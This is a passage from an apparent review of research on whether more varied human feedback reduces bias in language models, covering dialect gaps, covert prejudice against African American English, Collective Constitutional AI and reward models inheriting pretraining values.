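Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that majority voting suppresses minority views. But averaging also hides disagreement, and it did about as well as keeping every rating. Majority voting may instead have done poorly because each answer had about three raters choosing among five ratings. Three people will often give three different ratings, and the researchers broke ties at random, which would explain why majority voting did little better than picking one person.

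Requiring full agreement left very little data. Raters differed on about 85% of the 1,761 answers, so only about 260 would have remained. The results are good evidence against throwing ratings away, but they don't show that the discarded ratings were valuable because they came from minorities.

Other technical choices had sizeable effects. Training on the original five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.044 more than training on the same ratings converted to yes or no. When the researchers tuned for toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.139 more than GRPO did, about four times the difference between using women's and men's ratings.

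### Dialects and languages before and after tuning

Another approach is to measure bias before and after tuning. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) does this for four chatbots built on 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral models. People gave the feedback for only one, Llama 2 Chat, and GPT-4 gave it for the other three, so the study is mainly evidence about the effects of tuning, not about human crowds.

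To compare dialects, the researchers used transcripts of a word-guessing game played by speakers of American, Indian and Nigerian English. One player gave hints, and the model had to name the word the other player was trying to guess. Pretrained Llama was right only about 5% of the time and pretrained Mistral about 8%, with little difference between dialects. After training to imitate example answers, one version of Mistral improved its accuracy by 36.3 percentage points for American English, 27.9 for Nigerian English and 20.3 for Indian English.

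Across the models, tuning widened the accuracy gap between dialects from about one percentage point to as much as 17.1. Most of the widening happened during training on example answers. Preference tuning had much smaller effects, although it significantly improved one model's accuracy in American English.

Tuning could therefore have made the model more useful to speakers of all three varieties while widening the gap between them. It may also have exposed a gap that already existed, since a model that almost never guesses the word can't do much better in one dialect than in another. Yang found that pretrained models already predicted African American English less accurately, and Mire and colleagues found that reward models were less accurate on text converted into that dialect.

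The same training improved the models' performance in several languages, even though the developers wanted English chatbots. Ryan and colleagues tested reading comprehension in nine languages and found significant improvements in most and no significant declines. In a harder test, where models had to extract an answer from a passage, the results depended on the example answers used in training. About 13% of the examples for one model, Tülu, were in languages other than English, mostly because users had shared conversations in those languages. Tülu improved in six of the nine languages. Zephyr, whose examples were 99.9% English, got significantly worse in six.

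All four chatbots got 0.8% to 12.7% worse at extracting answers in Bengali. Tülu's training data contained 71 Bengali examples, and Zephyr's contained none. To improve language skills, a developer might gain more by adding examples in the missing languages than by recruiting more varied raters to compare English answers.

### Opinions about the world

Ryan and colleagues also measured how closely the models' answers to 245 survey questions matched those of people in seven countries. The table shows how much better Llama matched Americans than people in three other countries, before and after it became Llama 2 Chat. A negative figure means it matched people in the other country better.

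| Country compared with the United States | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3% | 4.5% |
| China | 1.4% | 3.1% |
| Nigeria | −2.5% | 3.5% |

The other chatbots showed similar trends. Their match with Germany and Australia did not change significantly relative to their match with the United States. Since GPT-4 supplied the feedback for three of the four, American raters cannot be the only cause. Llama 2 Chat learned from human raters, but Meta did not release the version from before preference tuning, so Ryan and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of the raters from that of the example answers.

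They also tested the reward model for Starling, one of the chatbots. They collected 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had the reward model score answers naming each of 181 countries. On average, it scored the United States above 99.4% of the others. For the 19 countries that also appeared in two Gallup polls, its ranking correlated strongly with Americans' opinions (0.93 for the 2017 poll and 0.85 for the 2023 poll).

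Starling's own preferences among countries correlated poorly with its reward model's ranking and remained close to those of other models built on Mistral. Ryan and colleagues suggest that the training prompts seldom included such questions, so the reward model had little chance to influence the answers. A biased reward model does not necessarily produce a biased chatbot, and a fairer one may not correct a chatbot's opinions on subjects that never come up in training.

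### Prejudice that names do not reveal

Some prejudice appears only when a model has to infer who is speaking. In 2024, Hofmann and colleagues tested this by adapting the matched-guise experiment, in which people hear the same message in two accents and judge the speakers. A model receives a tweet in African American English or a mainstream English version of it, followed by words such as "He is". Researchers then compare how likely the model is to continue with a given trait:

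association = average of log[ P(trait after dialect text) / P(trait after mainstream text) ]

If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.2% after the dialect version and 0.1% after the mainstream one, the score for that pair is log 2, or 0.69. A score of zero means dialect makes no difference. The score measures covert prejudice, because the prompt doesn't mention race. To measure overt prejudice, researchers name a racial group in the prompt.

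*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) notes that the models in Hofmann and colleagues' study described African Americans fairly positively when the prompt named their race, but negatively when only the dialect implied it. The contrast was strongest in newer models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This suggested that feedback had trained models to avoid openly racist statements without removing the underlying associations. But the newer models also differed from older ones in size, pretraining data and much else.

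In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test by measuring the same models before and after tuning. They tuned Llama 3 8B and a Mistral model on the crowdworkers' comparisons in Anthropic's HH dataset. All three tuning methods they used left Llama's pattern of covert associations largely unchanged, while its overt associations changed more.

The size of the changes helps explain this. With DPO and tweets matched for meaning, Llama's covert scores rose by an average of 0.175, with a standard deviation across traits of only 0.031. Almost every trait, good or bad, became more associated with African American English by a similar amount, so the contrast between good and bad traits stayed about the same. The overt scores fell by an average of 0.365 with a standard deviation of 0.232, so some traits changed much more than others. Changes to covert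 scores were also uneven when the tweets had different meanings, though the broad pattern was the same.

Before tuning, Llama associated both very unfavourable and very favourable traits with African American English, and neutral traits with mainstream English. Tuning did not remove overt prejudice. When African Americans were named explicitly, the traits that the models associated most strongly with them were still unfavourable on average.

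Barnhart and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 Turbo translate the HH data into African American English, but training on the translations did not remove the covert pattern either. They kept the original crowd's choices, so the experiment tested exposure to machine-written dialect, not feedback from people who speak it. Apparently no one has repeated the experiment with comparisons from a large group of dialect speakers.

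### A retest on newer models

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) found that covert prejudice persisted in Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model. The models rated 2,019 tweets in African American English and their mainstream versions on 12 traits, including intelligence, politeness and laziness. Mechanical Turk workers had written the mainstream versions for an earlier project. All three models date from 2024, so the results may not apply to the leading models of late 2026.

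The models generally rated the dialect versions less favourably. The difference grew when they saw both versions side by side, and was larger still when the prompt named the dialects. This last result conflicts with Hofmann and colleagues' finding that models were more positive when a prompt mentioned race, though naming a dialect is not quite the same as naming a race. It also contrasts with Sap and colleagues' experiment, in which human raters were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they knew its likely dialect. In other versions of Llama, side-by-side comparison did not consistently increase covert prejudice, but prejudice remained strong when the prompt named the dialect.

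AI judges often compare answers side by side. If the same prejudice affects their choices, a developer who replaces raters with an AI judge could make a model less likely to use the dialect. This is only a possibility, because Kondapally and colleagues tested judgements about traits rather than choices between answers.

They also tried to correct the prejudice without a crowd, by training each model to give a dialect tweet the same rating it had given the mainstream version. This reduced the differences for some traits when the models rated tweets separately, but not consistently when they compared tweets side by side.

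### Principles written by about 1,000 Americans

People can also influence a model by choosing its principles instead of comparing its answers. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. The two organisations recruited 1,002 American adults who were representative in age, gender, income and region, but they did not balance the sample by race and they screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI.

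Participants proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals, casting 38,252 votes in total. The researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, which left 275. Software then sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted, and scored each statement:

consensus = share agreeing in group 1 × share agreeing in group 2

Suppose 95% of one group and 20% of the other agree with a statement. If the first group is twice as large, 70% of all participants agree, but the consensus score is only 0.19. The researchers kept statements that scored at least about 0.72, merged similar ones and reworded them as instructions for choosing between answers.

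They trained one model on these public principles and another on the principles Anthropic used for Claude. Both models learned through constitutional AI, so an AI model judged the answers rather than the participants. Everything else was the same, including the human feedback on helpfulness.

The researchers measured stereotypes with BBQ, a set of questions whose context often doesn't give enough information for an answer. The publicly guided model had lower bias scores in all nine categories, with an especially large improvement for disability. It performed about as well as the other model in tests of knowledge (72.3% against 72.4%) and mathematics (85.6% against 85.2%). American raters found the two about equally helpful. On harmlessness, they slightly preferred the model with Anthropic's principles, by a margin equivalent to winning 53% of comparisons.

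This is the most encouraging result for public participation, and the design rules out many other explanations. But the results in all nine categories come from one pair of models, and the study did not include principles written by a less varied crowd. The improvement could have come from the content of the principles, regardless of who wrote them. For example, a developer could have written the public's instructions to give answers that are as unbiased and objective as possible and that accommodate people with disabilities.

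The model's political opinions also matched those of Americans across the political spectrum slightly less closely than the other model's did, by 2 to 3 percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model declined to give an opinion more often. A model can therefore show less stereotyping without representing people's views more closely.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) criticises the process as a kind of majority rule. The consensus score partly protects against this, because one large group cannot pass a statement that the other strongly opposes. It protects a small minority within either group much less. If speakers of a dialect made up 3% of each group and all voted against a statement, the statement could still score up to 0.94.

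### Values that come from pretraining

A varied crowd might still have less influence than its votes suggest, because the reward model trained on those votes starts as a language model that already has biases. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They used each model to score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as a reply to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

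In an earlier experiment, a reward model built on Llama scored variations of "Freedom" highest, while one built on Gemma scored "Love" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons. Across the ten reward models and 54 versions of the question, those based on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher, and those based on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. The differences were moderate (Cohen's *d* of 0.40 to 0.43). Christian and colleagues found the same contrast in versions of Llama and Gemma that had only been pretrained.

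They then trained their own reward models on identical data from public collections. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed only during about the first third of training. In a separate series using between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons, roughly 100,000 were needed to reduce the difference. Even that many did not close the gap between reward models built on Qwen and those built on Llama or Gemma. Another team's reward models still differed after more than 630,000 comparisons, perhaps because the team's training method was designed to preserve more of the original model.

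By that standard, PRISM has too few comparisons, while Community Alignment might have enough. The threshold is rough, because the experiments used small models and only two kinds of value. Results from one-word replies also may not hold for full answers, although earlier tests with slightly longer replies gave similar results.

### Can feedback undo what pretraining put in?

Pretraining can affect the final model because it sets how often the model gives each answer before tuning and can distort the rewards. Suppose that a pretrained model gives a secular answer four times as often as a religious one, and that a varied crowd is evenly divided between them. The even vote implies equal rewards, so tuning leaves the odds at four to one.

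Now suppose that the reward model still scores the secular answer 0.2 points higher because of its own pretraining. With a drift penalty of β = 0.1, tuning would make the secular answer about 30 times as likely as the religious one. These figures are invented, but they show how feedback from an evenly divided crowd could leave a model more one-sided than it was before tuning.

Feedback aimed at a particular lean can change a model's values much more. Zhang and colleagues moved Llama models towards traditional and survival values by using varied sets of answers and an AI judge that applied a single standard. Christian and colleagues' data, by contrast, came from general collections not designed to change how much a model valued freedom or love. A varied crowd is therefore more likely to reduce one-sided opinions if its members compare answers that differ in those opinions.

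Unequal performance is harder to correct with a more varied crowd when the cause is a lack of training text, as CARE's Japanese results suggest. *Dialect vs Demographics* puts African American English at between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets. Raters who speak the dialect could teach a reward model not to penalise its grammar, but they could not make up for the shortage of text.
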